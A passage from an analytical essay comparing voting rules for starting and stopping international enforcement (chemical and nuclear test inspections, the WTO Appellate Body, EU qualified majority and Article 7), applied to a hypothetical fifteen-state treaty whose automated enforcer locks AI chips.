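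The same rule would be dangerous when the halt was justified. Suppose ten states stop the enforcer because it has misread Westland's meters. A rival of Westland gives notice the next day, and all ten must vote again. If one is absent, the faulty system restarts. Requiring three notices would not help much, since five states refuse to help Westland in any case. It would be more useful to make a notice valid only if independent engineers certify that they have found and repaired the fault, much as the end of sanctions on the former Yugoslavia depended on a report from the secretary-general.

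A similar clause that stopped enforcement instead of restoring it would help Northland. Suppose one state could declare the enforcer faulty, and the enforcer would stop after thirty days unless the parties voted to keep it running, with vetoes allowed. Northland would give notice, Southland would veto the vote to continue, and two states would end enforcement that the other thirteen wanted. Nobody worried about Iran's right to trigger the snapback because Iran could only hurt itself by using it, whereas an accused state has the strongest reason to trigger a rule that stops the enforcer.

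In 2020 governments could ignore a notice they thought invalid, but they would not be able to do so if their chips were locked. An enforcer that accepted a notice from any state on the treaty's original list would have resumed locking chips at midnight on the thirtieth day, regardless of what thirteen governments thought. The treaty would have to define who counts as a party after a withdrawal, and name a tribunal that could rule on a notice before the delay ran out.

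An AI enforcement system would partly close the gap between restoring a rule and applying it. Once it had a valid credential, it could lock chips without a committee chair, and two objecting governments could not stop it by refusing to attend a meeting. But it would still depend on people to repair meters, add new chip models to its records and approve software updates. If each of those jobs needed every state's agreement, one or two states could block the work and let a restarted system deteriorate.

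Security Council Report's suggestions for the chairs could be adapted for those jobs. It suggests that continuing members could keep their posts, so that each year's negotiations covered only the vacancies. A deputy could take over when a chair leaves, or the Council could fill posts in alphabetical order or by lot. Under the fifteen states' treaty, engineers would stay in office until the parties agreed on successors. The parties would also have to fill each post separately, so that a dispute over Westland's meters did not leave the rest of the system without staff.

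## Chemical and nuclear test inspections: votes to stop and votes to start

Like the Iran snapback, two arms control treaties let a single state make a complaint. The complaint is a demand that international inspectors search another state's territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, the inspection goes ahead unless members vote to stop it. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, it goes ahead only if members vote to start it. Many of the same diplomats worked on both, so the treaties offer a rare comparison of the two defaults.

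### One accusation under two rules

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request a challenge inspection, a short-notice search of any site in another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The request goes to the 41-member Executive Council, and inspectors begin to prepare at once. The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection by a vote of three quarters of all its members, or 31 votes, and may do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision.

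The test ban treaty, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996), also lets any member request an inspection, in this case to find out whether a nuclear explosion took place. Its 51-member Executive Council would have 96 hours to decide, and inspectors could go only if at least 30 members voted yes. The accuser and the accused could join the discussion but not vote.

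If everyone could vote, an accused state would need 31 of 41 members to vote against a chemical weapons inspection to stop it. It could prevent a nuclear test inspection if 22 of 51 members did not vote yes. Absences widen the gap. Suppose the accuser and the accused both sit on the Council but can't vote, and ten other members are absent. In the chemical case, the 29 remaining voters are too few to stop the inspection. In the nuclear case, 39 voters remain, and ten of them can block the inspection by not voting yes.

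Barring the accuser and the accused from voting also has opposite effects under the two treaties. The chemical convention requires three quarters of all members to stop an inspection, so the accuser loses nothing, because not voting already favours inspection. The accused loses a vote to stop. Under the test ban treaty, the accuser loses a yes vote that it needs, while the accused loses nothing, because not voting has the same effect as voting no. A treaty that bars both sides from voting on an enforcer therefore helps whichever side the default already favours, though the rule may look neutral.

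The test ban treaty also changes its default several times during an inspection:

| Decision | Votes required | Deadline | Result if nobody votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical: carry out a challenge inspection | 31 of 41 to stop it | 12 hours | It goes ahead |
| Test ban: begin an inspection | 30 of 51 to start it | 96 hours | No inspection |
| Test ban: continue after the first progress report | 26 to stop it | 72 hours | It continues |
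| Test ban: drill for evidence | 26 to allow it | 72 hours | No drilling |
| Test ban: go beyond 60 days, by up to 70 more | 26 to allow it | 72 hours | It ends |
| Test ban: end early, on the inspectors' advice | 34 to carry on | 72 hours | It ends |

Inspections are hard to start and hard to interrupt, but extending one or making it more intrusive takes new consent. Trade and budget enforcement also use votes to stop.

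### How the default changed in three years

*Unfinished Business* (Johnson, 2009), a history of the test ban talks, begins with the chemical weapons negotiations. In 1984 the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". After the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev indicated in 1988 that he could agree, US intelligence agencies had to consider the prospect of foreign inspectors at American sites, and in 1991 Washington proposed a much slower and weaker procedure. China, India, Iran and Pakistan cautiously approved this version, while Canada, France, Germany and the Netherlands opposed any weakening. The case for intrusive searches grew stronger after the Gulf War, when it was discovered that Iraq had evaded nuclear inspectors. The United States then accepted an Australian and British compromise that kept short-notice inspections but let the inspected state protect unrelated secrets.

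In the test ban talks, the United States argued for what negotiators called a red light, under which an inspection would go ahead unless a majority of the Council voted against it. It feared that requiring a vote to start would lead to politicking and delay while evidence such as aftershocks and short-lived radioactive gases disappeared. China, India, Israel, Pakistan and Russia wanted a green light, under which an inspection would need approval from two thirds or three quarters of the Council. They feared harassment and spying, and Israel worried that hostile neighbours would demand repeated access to its nuclear site at Dimona.

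The type of evidence mattered to some governments as much as the voting threshold. The talks had produced a worldwide network of monitoring stations, whose data every member could see. Iran, which had been wary of intrusive inspections, proposed a red light under which three quarters of the Council would have to vote to stop an inspection, provided that requests could rest only on data from the network. Australia proposed a red light for requests based on the network and a green light for requests based only on a state's own intelligence. The United States insisted that its own intelligence count as evidence. China first opposed this, then accepted it and, according to ACRONYM Reports' *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), concentrated on making inspections harder to approve.

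Jaap Ramaker, who chaired the talks, proposed a green light with a simple majority of 26 votes. The United States had wanted a red light but was willing to accept this, since it made inspections harder to approve only when members were absent or abstained. China feared that the United States and its allies would outnumber it on the Council, so it asked for two thirds, or 34 votes, and threatened not to sign. In August 1996 the two countries settled on 30, halfway between the two numbers.

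The chemical convention had not yet taken effect, so governments could not have learned from experience that its rule was too loose. Most of those that wanted a vote to start inspections had been uneasy about intrusive inspections all along. In 1996 they had more to protect, and China could credibly threaten to stay out of a treaty that depended on its signature. The 30-vote rule is therefore stronger evidence of what a reluctant power will demand than of which rule works better.

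### A right that nobody has used

In 1992 some people involved in the chemical weapons talks expected at least three or four challenge inspections a year, as Robert Mathews recalls in Thakur and Haru's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006). No state had requested one by 2020, when Greengarden published *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, and none appears to have done so since. The test ban treaty is still not in force, so the Council that would vote on inspections does not exist. All 44 states on a list annexed to the treaty must ratify it first, and at the end of 2008 nine had not. Its monitoring network already works, and in 2006 twenty stations detected a North Korean nuclear test.

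No Council has ever had to decide within 12 hours whether to stop an inspection, or within 96 hours whether to start one. Several countries have run trial challenge inspections with teams of about ten people. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) describes a workshop that worked through a larger, invented case. In the scenario, the Council met within hours and lacked the votes to stop the inspection. The team needed thirty inspectors, but the two airlines that flew to the accused country could each carry only ten of them a day.

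The United States, Iran and Cuba each accused another government of breaking the convention, but none of them asked for an inspection. The United States repeatedly accused Iran, and in 2003 it told the convention's first review conference that Iran had stockpiled several kinds of chemical agent. Iran denied it and accused the United States in return. Cuba accused the United States of violations at the US base at Guantánamo Bay.

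Syria is harder to explain. It joined the convention in 2013, and Greengarden cites research that documented at least 336 chemical attacks during its civil war and attributed about 98% of them to the government. On 7 April 2018 a chlorine bomb killed about 43 people in the town of Douma. A week later the United States, Britain and France fired more than a hundred missiles at three sites that they linked to Syria's chemical weapons. Greengarden asks why the three countries had not sent inspectors if they knew the sites that well.

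The three allies had enough support on the Council to prevent it from stopping an inspection. Greengarden counts twelve members that had condemned Syria and backed the strikes. If the allies had requested an inspection together, all three would have had to sit out the decision, leaving nine. If eight members had refused to vote against the inspection, the others could not have reached the 31 votes needed to stop it, and every abstention would have helped too.

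### Why nobody asked

In his chapter on challenge inspections in Thakur and Haru's book, law professor Masahiko Asada gives several reasons for the American reluctance. An accused state can retaliate with a request of its own. A search that finds nothing may make a guilty state look innocent. A request has to set out its grounds, which may expose intelligence sources. General relations with the accused state also matter.

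Greengarden thinks the fear of retaliation is manageable because the Council would reject a vengeful request as frivolous. That seems too optimistic, since rejection would take 31 votes and only eleven other members had clearly sided with the United States on Syria. The low threshold that makes it easy to accuse Syria also makes it easy for Syria to accuse others. A 1998 American law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, but doing so would put the United States in breach of the convention. Under the test ban rule, a vengeful request would need 30 yes votes and would probably fail. An easy trigger may therefore discourage some of the states it is meant to help, though this can't be checked because there have been no inspections under either treaty.

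The fear that an inspection would find nothing also has a basis. The accused state may have about five days between learning which site inspectors want to see and having to let them in, and it can cover equipment and remove sensitive papers. Some experts doubt that five days is enough to clean up a weapons plant, since traces linger in the equipment, but chlorine disperses quickly. A clean result can also be ambiguous. Inspectors visited Syria's research centre at Barzah twice in 2017, under a separate Council decision, and found no sign of a violation, but Syria had more than five weeks' notice of the first visit and the inspectors did not see every area. Despite the clean results, Barzah was one of the three sites bombed in 2018, which counts against Asada's suggestion that a failed search would constrain the United States.

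On intelligence, Greengarden replies that thousands of videos of Syrian attacks were already public. Those videos would support an accusation, but a request for an inspection must also name a place to search, and a video of a gas attack does not show where the gas came from. American officials believed that Syria had scattered its remaining chemicals, some of them in schools and apartment buildings.

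For Syria, the best explanation is probably that other tools were less trouble. The 2016 Council decision had already provided for inspections of Barzah twice a year. A fact-finding mission, set up in 2014, could establish whether an attack had taken place. In 2018 members created a team to name the attackers, and its first report blamed the Syrian air force for sarin and chlorine attacks in March 2017, according to AFP's *Western powers seek condemnation of Syria over sarin attacks* (2020). The mission and the team dealt with attacks that had already happened, and none of the three tools gave inspectors the right to search an undeclared depot at short notice.

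After the government of Bashar al-Assad fell, inspections resumed with a more cooperative government, and the chemical weapons organization restored Syria's voting rights in July 2026 (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights*, 2026). By September, the Syrian authorities had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs that remained in the country's chemical stockpile, the first such work since 2014 (Al-Monitor, *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge*, 2026). The bombs presumably date from Assad's time. It is uncertain whether a challenge inspection would have found them, since the accuser would have had to know where to look.

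The right to request a challenge inspection may deter some members from cheating even if nobody uses it, as supporters can argue, but it did not deter Syria. Britain has argued that deterrence requires fairly regular use, while India has argued that a search should be exceptional, like entering another person's house. States treat a request as a grave accusation, so each year without one makes the first more awkward. Asada suggests that a state could ease this awkwardness by requesting an inspection of an ally over a technical question. In 1989 Britain proposed a lighter kind of inspection that implied no accusation, but developing countries objected to further searches of their industry.

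### Lessons for starting and stopping an enforcer

The reluctance that has left challenge inspections unused would apply only in part to the fifteen states. Under the chemical convention, an accuser takes a diplomatic risk for a benefit it shares with everyone else. Westland, with its hospitals' software down, would call a vote the same day, and so would Northland, with its training run interrupted. The other thirteen would hesitate because they would have to decide whether to antagonize a neighbour over a fault that had not affected them, and a low threshold would not change that. However, an enforcer that detects breaches by itself spares governments from having to accuse one another, which is one of the better arguments for building it.

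As in the Australian proposal, the default could depend on the evidence. The enforcer could lock chips based on meter readings that all fifteen states can check, unless ten states voted to stop it. If the only evidence were one government's secret intelligence, a lock could require nine votes in favour. Northland and its three allies could then block a lock if any three other states did not vote, a drawback that some governments might accept to avoid acting on another state's claims.

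The test ban treaty's rule for ending an inspection early seems even more useful. If the inspectors recommend stopping, the inspection stops unless two thirds of the Council vote to continue. The fifteen states could give independent engineers the same power, so that a halt they recommended would take effect unless ten states voted to keep the enforcer running. The five states that refuse to help Westland would need five more votes to block a halt. If Northland bribed the engineers to recommend one, the eleven states outside its group could overrule them with one vote to spare.

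States could also practise by halting the enforcer for an hour every few months, which is too short a time to help a state that is violating the treaty. A vote to stop the enforcer would then no longer be an unprecedented insult, and engineers would learn whether the chips respond to the shutdown command.

A voting threshold does not protect an enforcer from a state that stops paying for it. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the chemical weapons organization was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid, and warned that it might have to pause its work in Syria. A month earlier, *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) reported that the United States had halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. Under the test ban treaty,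 a member that owed two full years' contributions would normally lose its vote. That penalty would do little to deter a state that wanted the enforcer to stop and could stop it by not paying.

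## The World Trade Organization's appeals court: stopped by one member without a vote to stop it

Besides withholding money, a state can stop an institution by blocking appointments to it. The United States did this to the appeals court of the World Trade Organization (WTO). The WTO has about 166 members and administers agreements that limit tariffs, subsidies and other barriers to trade. A member that thinks another has broken the rules can take the dispute to a panel, normally of three specialists. If the panel agrees and the loser does not comply, the winner can seek permission to raise tariffs against the loser. Appeals go to the Appellate Body, a standing court with seven seats.

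### How rulings took effect before and after 1995

Until 1995, trade disputes came under an older treaty, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). A panel's ruling had no legal force until the member governments adopted it, and any member, including the loser, could block adoption. In 1988 the European Economic Community conceded that this made the loser "both judge and jury in its own case" (Lamp 2025, *Arrested norm development*). But it also defended the veto, arguing that rulings interpret the treaty as well as settle disputes, so without a veto a state could find itself bound by obligations it had never accepted.

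Rubini (2021) reports that governments adopted about 80% of panel reports, even though the losing government could veto them. That figure may overstate how well the system worked, since a state that expected a veto might not have brought a case. It also covers a long period in which the system got worse. By the late 1980s and early 1990s, according to Pauwelyn, losing governments had blocked a series of rulings and the system had almost come to a halt.

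The WTO's founders reversed the rule, so since 1995 a ruling has taken effect unless the members agree by consensus to reject it. Under this rule, called reverse consensus, the winning member would have to help reject a ruling in its own favor. The members have never rejected a ruling this way. The European Union later used a milder version, a reverse majority, for some of its budget penalties. Hudec, in *New WTO Dispute Settlement Procedure*, describes the change as a potential surrender of sovereignty, which governments limited by scheduling a review of the whole procedure after four years.

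The accused state can still cause a short delay by refusing the first request for a panel, but a second request succeeds automatically. On 24 November 2026 the United States refused Brazil's first request for a panel on new American tariffs, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026), but Brazil can ask again.

### How the judges ran out

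The founders required ordinary consensus, not reverse consensus, to appoint judges to the Appellate Body, so a single objection leaves a seat empty. This rule is fragile in a large organization. If each of 166 members had an independent 1% chance a year of blocking an appointment, at least one would do so in 81% of years.

Judges serve four-year terms, and each appeal needs three of them. The American veto began under President Obama in 2016, and Pauwelyn notes that the Trump and Biden administrations continued it. Japan's trade ministry (METI) reports in *Developments Around the WTO Appellate Body* that from June 2017 the judges' terms ended one after another and nobody replaced them. By December 2019 one judge remained, too few to hear a case, and a year later there were none.

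While the appeals court is empty, a losing state can block a ruling by appealing it, which in effect restores its old veto. Under the WTO's rules, members cannot consider a ruling for adoption until any appeal is complete, as the law firm Freshfields explains, and no appeal can be completed without judges to hear it. Trade lawyers call this move appealing into the void. Kawase counted 32 disputes stuck in this way by the end of February 2025.

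| What a dissatisfied member wants to do | Members that must go along with it |
|---|---|
| Block a ruling, before 1995 | 1 |
| Reject a ruling, since 1995 | All, including the winner |
| Overrule the judges' reading of a treaty | Three quarters, or about 125 |
| Keep a judge's seat empty | 1 |
| Freeze a ruling by appeal, since December 2019 | 1, the loser |

### The American case against the court

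The United States says the court was faulty. The US Trade Representative's *Report on the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization* (2020) traces US concerns back more than twenty years. It says the judges missed their 90-day deadline, kept hearing cases after their terms had ended, reopened questions of fact that belonged to the panels, gave opinions that no dispute required and treated their own past decisions as binding. Its most serious charge is that they created obligations governments had never negotiated.

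The standard example is "zeroing", a way of calculating duties on goods that a foreign company exports at unfairly low prices. Officials set the duty by comparing many sales with a fair price. Under zeroing, they count the difference as zero for any sale above that price, so it cannot offset sales below it and the duty is higher. The Appellate Body repeatedly ruled against the practice, and the United States argued that nothing in the treaty forbade it. In October 2026 the American delegation said it had found 56 examples of the court exceeding its powers between 2000 and 2019.

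The members could lawfully overrule the judges by adopting an authoritative interpretation of a WTO agreement with a three-quarters majority, but in thirty years they have never done so. Lamp explains that under GATT a government could simply reject a reading it disliked, whereas in the WTO it must write a better one, take it through the WTO's councils and get the support of about 125 members, or in practice all of them.

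The United States was partly responsible for this. Andrew Stoler, a senior American negotiator at the time, recalled that Washington and some allies feared developing countries would use votes to undo the new agreements, so they drafted the decision-making rules to be unusable. Lamp finds support for his account in the 1991 draft, which made majority voting the normal method and let members interpret the agreements without the hurdles added later. The threshold the negotiators set eventually kept the United States from making a change it thought was needed.

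Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) Appellate Body* lists the main replies that the court's defenders make to the American complaints: the court was short of resources, the agreements are often vague, and interpreting any treaty leaves room for choice. IELP Blog's *Statement on USTR Report on the Appellate Body* (2020) calls the American report "sophomoric" and says that the United States chronically breaks WTO rules and has lost far more cases than any other member. That record does little to show whether the complaints are justified, because a country that often loses has reason to complain whether the court is fair or biased.

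Lamp blames the members as much as the judges. If they had clarified the rule on unfairly low prices after the first zeroing case, they could have avoided decades of litigation. They could also have told the judges what to do when a case would overrun the 90 days. One obstacle was the WTO's habit of bargaining, in which other governments expected concessions even for an interpretation that merely restored the original deal. Robert Lighthizer, the trade representative behind the 2020 report, offered a different explanation. He argued that members preferred to win through lawsuits what they could not get by negotiation. Lamp replies that this does not explain why members never used their power to overrule the results.

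Some of the complaints, such as the missed deadlines, are easy to check. Three administrations from both parties blocked appointments, so the objections went beyond one president's irritation. But the United States has done little to show what would satisfy it. The paper it circulated in July 2023, during talks on repairing the system, contained no proposals, according to Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026).

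The U.S. halt has also failed to correct the alleged errors, though it has made rulings easier to escape. IISD's *Unappealable but not Unappealing*, a close reading of panel rulings since 2019, finds that panels still largely follow the Appellate Body's old decisions.

### The court in 2026

At the meeting of 24 November 2026, Colombia asked for the 102nd time, on behalf of 132 members, to begin filling the vacancies. The United States refused, repeating its April answer that its fundamental concerns remained unaddressed (USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026)). Colombia replied that talks about reform were no reason to keep the court closed and that the treaty obliges members to fill vacancies as they arise. The 132 are about four fifths of the membership, more than enough to adopt an authoritative interpretation, but they cannot appoint a judge while the United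 States objects.

The United States has since appealed to the empty court itself. On 30 January 2026 a panel upheld China's claims that a bonus in American clean-energy tax credits discriminated against imports (South Centre, *IRA Panel Ruling and the Crisis of WTO Reform*, 2026). The bonus goes to projects that use enough American-made components. *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026) reports that the United States appealed the ruling in February, at the same meeting where it blocked new judges for the 95th time.

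The United States made appeals into the void possible, but any member that loses a case can file one, and other governments do. Indonesia appealed a ruling on its raw materials into the void after failing to take up repeated European offers of another appeal procedure, according to *EU Statements at the Dispute Settlement Body Meeting, 24 February 2026* (2026), from the European Union's diplomatic service, the EEAS. In November 2025 Indonesia and the European Union both appealed parts of a ruling on steel duties.

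The procedure the Europeans offered is the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). Its participants agree that arbitrators will hear appeals in disputes between them. The ministers' statement *Supporting the Rules-Based Multilateral Trading System* (WTO, 2026) lists 34 participants, counting the European Union as one. They include China, Japan, Brazil and the United Kingdom, but not the United States, India or Indonesia. Few appeals have gone to arbitration. *Appeals After the Appellate Body*, which covers the first three years without a working court, examines two, one over Colombian duties on frozen fries and one over Turkish rules on medicines.

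Pauwelyn considers the arrangement the best option for the foreseeable future. Like the monitoring team that replaced the UN's North Korea panel, it avoids a veto by leaving out the state that used one, so it cannot bind that state. Freshfields notes that some members have also passed laws that let them retaliate on their own when the loser appeals to the defunct court. These laws restore some pressure, but they let the winner decide for itself that its case is good enough.

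Members missed their own 2024 deadline for reforming the system, and according to Trade β Blog there was no known movement on reform between December 2024 and early September 2026. In October 2026 the members held an information session that covered, among other things, making panel reports final. This would take only a small change to the text, but a losing member could no longer block a ruling by appealing, and refusing to appoint judges would no longer protect anyone.

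### Every input has its own threshold

An enforcer needs people, money, equipment and electricity as well as permission to run. If supplying one of these takes the consent of *a* states out of *n*, then n − a + 1 states can withhold it, which is the blocking minority again. When *k* votes are needed for a formal shutdown, the number of states that can really stop the enforcer is

the smallest of k, n − a₁ + 1, n − a₂ + 1, and so on for every input

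In the WTO, *k* was the whole membership, but *a* for judges was also the whole membership, which made the real threshold one.

The table applies this to the fifteen states, using invented but plausible arrangements. Where particular states supply an input, the third column gives the smallest group of suppliers that could cut it off.

| What the enforcer needs | Arrangement | Fewest states that can stop it | When it would stop |
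|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to run | Ten votes shut it down | 10 | At once |
| Software updates | Ten states must approve each one | 6 | When new chip models become common |
| Money | Two states each pay 30%, and it needs half its budget | 2 | When its reserves run out |
| Electricity and network links | Three sites in three states, of which it needs two | 2 | Within hours |
| Engineers and tribunal judges | All fifteen must approve each appointment | 1 | As terms end, over several years |
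| Replacement hardware | One state makes the servers | 1 | When the spares run out |

Under the formal rule, Northland needs nine allies to shut the system down. If it makes the servers, it could do so alone by withholding parts, but this would be slow. The American veto took more than three years to close the Appellate Body, and a state that wanted to run an illegal training job next month could not wait that long. It could, however, start withholding parts years before it meant to cheat. A shutdown by attrition also requires no finding that anything is wrong. The United States has stated its objections month after month, but no rule obliges it to convince anyone. Some proposed chips would stop working unless somebody renewed their licences, and those renewals would be another input a state could withhold.

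The obvious protection is to raise the number of states needed to stop the system. The fifteen states could keep several years of spare parts, pay into a reserve fund before switching the system on, and place its sites so that no two friendly states host a majority of them. For appointments, they could use reverse voting, so that a nominee takes office unless ten states object. If officials are to stay on until their successors arrive, the treaty itself has to provide for it. The Appellate Body relied on its own working rules to let judges finish their cases after their terms expired, and this became one of the United States' complaints.

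The states would also have to decide what happens when an input is missing. Suppose a tribunal hears appeals against chip locks. If an appeal suspends the lock, Northland can block new judges, wait until the tribunal is empty and then appeal to suspend its lock indefinitely. If the lock stays on during an appeal, an empty tribunal leaves Westland with nowhere to take its complaint when the enforcer misreads its meters. A deadline might help in both cases. If the tribunal had not heard an appeal within thirty days, the appeal would pass to arbitrators drawn by lot from a list the states had agreed on before the enforcer started work.

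They might still want to leave one input easy to cut. If a faulty system disrupted a vote or ignored its result, cutting power to its sites would stop it, and any two of the three host states in the example could arrange that within hours. This would be a useful last resort, but it would also let Northland stop the system by winning over only two governments, so the choice of hosts would matter as much as the voting rule.

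One WTO member could close the whole appeals court, but correcting a single interpretation took about 125 members, so a government with a limited grievance had good reason to close the court instead. The fifteen states could make correction easier than shutdown by requiring eight votes to correct how the enforcer reads a clause and ten to shut it down. *Decision Making in the World Trade Organization* (2005) suggested something similar for the WTO as a whole, keeping consensus as the normal practice but with "a visible shadow of a vote" behind it, so that members would block only to defend important interests. For the enforcer's judges and engineers, the states could seek consensus for sixty days and then appoint by ten votes. Northland would then need five allies to keep a seat empty, whereas the United States needed none at the WTO.

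## European Union voting rules: blocking minorities, reverse majorities and two violators who shield each other

At the WTO, one member's objection can leave a judge's seat empty. The European Union (EU), whose 27 member states make binding law together, has replaced that kind of veto with weighted voting on most subjects. It still requires unanimity on a few, including sanctions on other countries and the finding that a member has seriously breached the union's basic values. The same governments use several voting thresholds, and they have sometimes moved a decision from one to another because the first had stopped working.

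### Counting states and people

Governments vote on EU laws in the Council of the EU, usually on a proposal from the European Commission, the union's executive. According to *Qualified majority*, an official Council guide, a proposal passes if at least 55% of the states (15 of 27) vote for it and those states have at least 65% of the EU's population. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against. If the proposal does not come from the Commission, 72% of the states, now 20, must agree (Poptcheva and Devaney, 2014).

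Thirteen states of any size can therefore block a proposal. A smaller group can also block it if the group includes at least four states and has more than 35% of the EU's population. If only three states oppose a proposal, it passes however many people they represent.

The Council updates the population figures every January, but the shares change slowly. Germany had 18.54% of the population in a Law360 Canada list that appears to date from 2020. Agence Europe's *Updating of EU Member States' population figures for calculating qualified majority voting* (2024) gives its share for 2025 as 18.49%. The table uses the older list.

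| Voting against | States in favour | Their share of the population | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, France, Italy | 24 | 52.8% | Passes, since only three oppose |
| Germany, France, Italy, Malta | 23 | 52.7% | Fails |
| Germany, France, Hungary, Slovakia | 23 | 63.1% | Fails |
| Germany, Poland, Hungary, Slovakia | 23 | 69.6% | Passes |
| The thirteen smallest states | 14 | About 90% | Fails |

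Without the four-state minimum, Germany and France could block any law with only Hungary's help, since the three together have 35.7% of the population. The Greek Ministry of Justice's *The new voting system in the Council of Ministers* explains that the minimum exists to stop a very small number of the most populous states from blocking laws. It is a weak limit, because the three largest states need only one more, which could be Malta, with 0.11% of the population.

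The EU used to limit its largest members in a different way. According to Destatis' *New method of calculating a qualified majority*, each state had a fixed number of votes from 1957 until 2014. In the last version Germany had 29 and Malta 3, although Germany had well over a hundred times as many people. Counting population instead moved power towards the large states. Transport & Environment, a campaign group, calculated that Poland, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia together had almost two thirds of a blocking minority under the old rules and a little over one third under the new ones.

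The fifteen treaty states could borrow both conditions. Suppose again that three large states have five votes each and the other twelve have one each, and that stopping the enforcer takes 18 of the 27 votes. The treaty could add that at least nine states must vote to stop, and that the motion passes even without 18 votes if fewer than four states refuse.

| States voting to stop | Votes, of 27 | Weighted votes alone | With both conditions |
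|---|---|---|---|
| 3 large, 3 small | 18 | Stops | Runs |
| 2 large, 8 small | 18 | Stops | Stops |
| 1 large, 12 small | 17 | Runs | Stops |
| 1 large, 10 small | 15 | Runs | Runs |

In the first row, three large states and a few dependants can no longer end enforcement for everyone. In the third row, two large rivals of Westland can no longer keep a faulty enforcer running against the wishes of the other thirteen states. Neither condition has much of a downside, because the four-state minimum matters only when at least twelve states already want to stop. The minimum therefore doesn't benefit Westland when five states refuse to help, as in the earlier examples.

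In the EU, groups of states too small to block a vote can still delay it. States with 55% of the population needed for a blocking minority can have a vote postponed while the Council looks for a compromise, under a declaration attached to the current EU treaty and summarized by CVCE, a research centre on European history. That is about 19% of the EU's population, so Germany needs one small ally. An enforcer's treaty should be wary of copying this, because a postponed vote leaves Westland's hospitals without their software.

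On ordinary laws, one or two dissenting countries are outvoted. In October 2025 the Council approved a ban on Russian gas with only Hungary and Slovakia against, according to European Pravda's *EU Council approves full phase-out of Russian oil and gas* (2025). Two months later the same two countries voted against a scheme for sharing the burden of migration and four more abstained, according to a notice from the Council of the EU (2025). The scheme still passed because the six countries had only about 17% of the population.

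### Hungary and Poland

Article 7 of the EU's founding treaty provides for suspending some of a member's rights, including its vote, in three steps. First, four fifths of the other governments can declare a clear risk that the member will seriously breach the EU's values, which include democracy and the rule of law. All the others must then agree that a serious and persistent breach exists, although an abstention does not count as a refusal. A qualified majority can then suspend the rights. The accused state has no vote at any step.

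The Commission began a case against Poland in December 2017, mainly over its treatment of the courts, and the European Parliament began one against Hungary in September 2018. Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, promised to veto sanctions on Poland, and Poland's government promised to do the same for Hungary. Each country was recused from its own case and couldn't veto sanctions against itself, but its ally's veto was enough to block them.

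Genovese (2026), in *MEPs on track to end article 7 'nuclear option' against Hungary*, reports that neither case reached the sanctions stage. The mutual promise explains only part of this. Declaring a clear risk takes 21 votes from the 26 other members, so Poland could not have prevented it alone, yet the Council never voted on it. Instead it held hearings, including the eighth on Hungary in May 2025, according to European Movement Ireland (2025), and the ninth that October. In November 2025 the Parliament voted 415 to 193 for a resolution that deplored the lack of decisive action (European Parliament's *Existence of a clear risk of a serious breach by Hungary*). Governments may have seen little point in antagonizing a neighbour when they expected a veto at the next step. They may also have disliked accusing one another, a likely reason no state has requested a challenge inspection for chemical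 weapons.

The procedure resolved neither case, but voters replaced both governments. The Commission closed the Polish case in 2024, after Donald Tusk's coalition took office. Hungary, which had lost Poland's protection, found another protector in Slovakia, whose prime minister, Robert Fico, promised in January 2024 to oppose taking away Hungary's vote. Péter Magyar succeeded Orbán in May 2026 and asked the EU to end the case. He told reporters that the Parliament must first withdraw its complaint and the Council must then close the proceedings (The Jordan Times' *Hungary seeks Irish help to end EU censure proceedings*).

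Withdrawing the complaint takes the votes of 480 of the Parliament's 719 members, by Genovese's count. The largest group, the centre-right European People's Party, has 184 members, includes Magyar's party and has called for an end to the case (EPP Group's *End Article 7 proceedings against Hungary* (2026)). The groups to its right have almost 200 and are likely to agree, which leaves the motion about a hundred votes short. On 7 December the Socialists were demanding further reforms, and the question had become linked to a reshuffle of posts in the Parliament, according to Euronews' *Socialists put brakes on Hungary's bid to end EU rule-of-law scrutiny* (2026). Northland could meet the same difficulty after a change of government, because if lifting its lock takes a vote, other states will want something in return.

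### A lower threshold for money

The EU had more success with a rule that a single ally could not block. Since 2021 it has been able to withhold funds, by qualified majority, from a member whose breaches of the rule of law put the EU budget at risk. In December 2022, eight months after the Commission opened the case, the Council froze €6.3 billion meant for Hungary, and Poland alone could not have prevented it. This procedure is separate from Article 7, as bne IntelliNews' *Hungary nears exit from Article 7 procedure after Magyar-Metsola talks* notes, and the EU withheld other money from Hungary under other rules. In 2026 the EU announced that it would release more than €16 billion if Magyar's reforms stayed on track.

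It is hard to say whether the frozen money helped to defeat Orbán. The freeze led to some changes to the courts, but it did not persuade his government to meet all the conditions. Hungary also bargained the penalty down. The Commission had proposed freezing €7.5 billion while Hungary was holding up an €18 billion loan to Ukraine and a minimum tax on large companies, both of which needed unanimity. Hungary dropped those objections in the deal that set the lower figure. A state that cannot veto its own penalty can use its veto over something else to reduce it, so the fifteen states would have to look at every other decision they make together, inside and outside the treaty.

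### Excluding everyone under accusation

The legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele suggested opening cases against Hungary and Poland together, so that neither could vote on the other. The EU never tried this. The treaty excludes only the state in question from the vote, and lawyers could dispute whether that exclusion extends to a second state with a case of its own.

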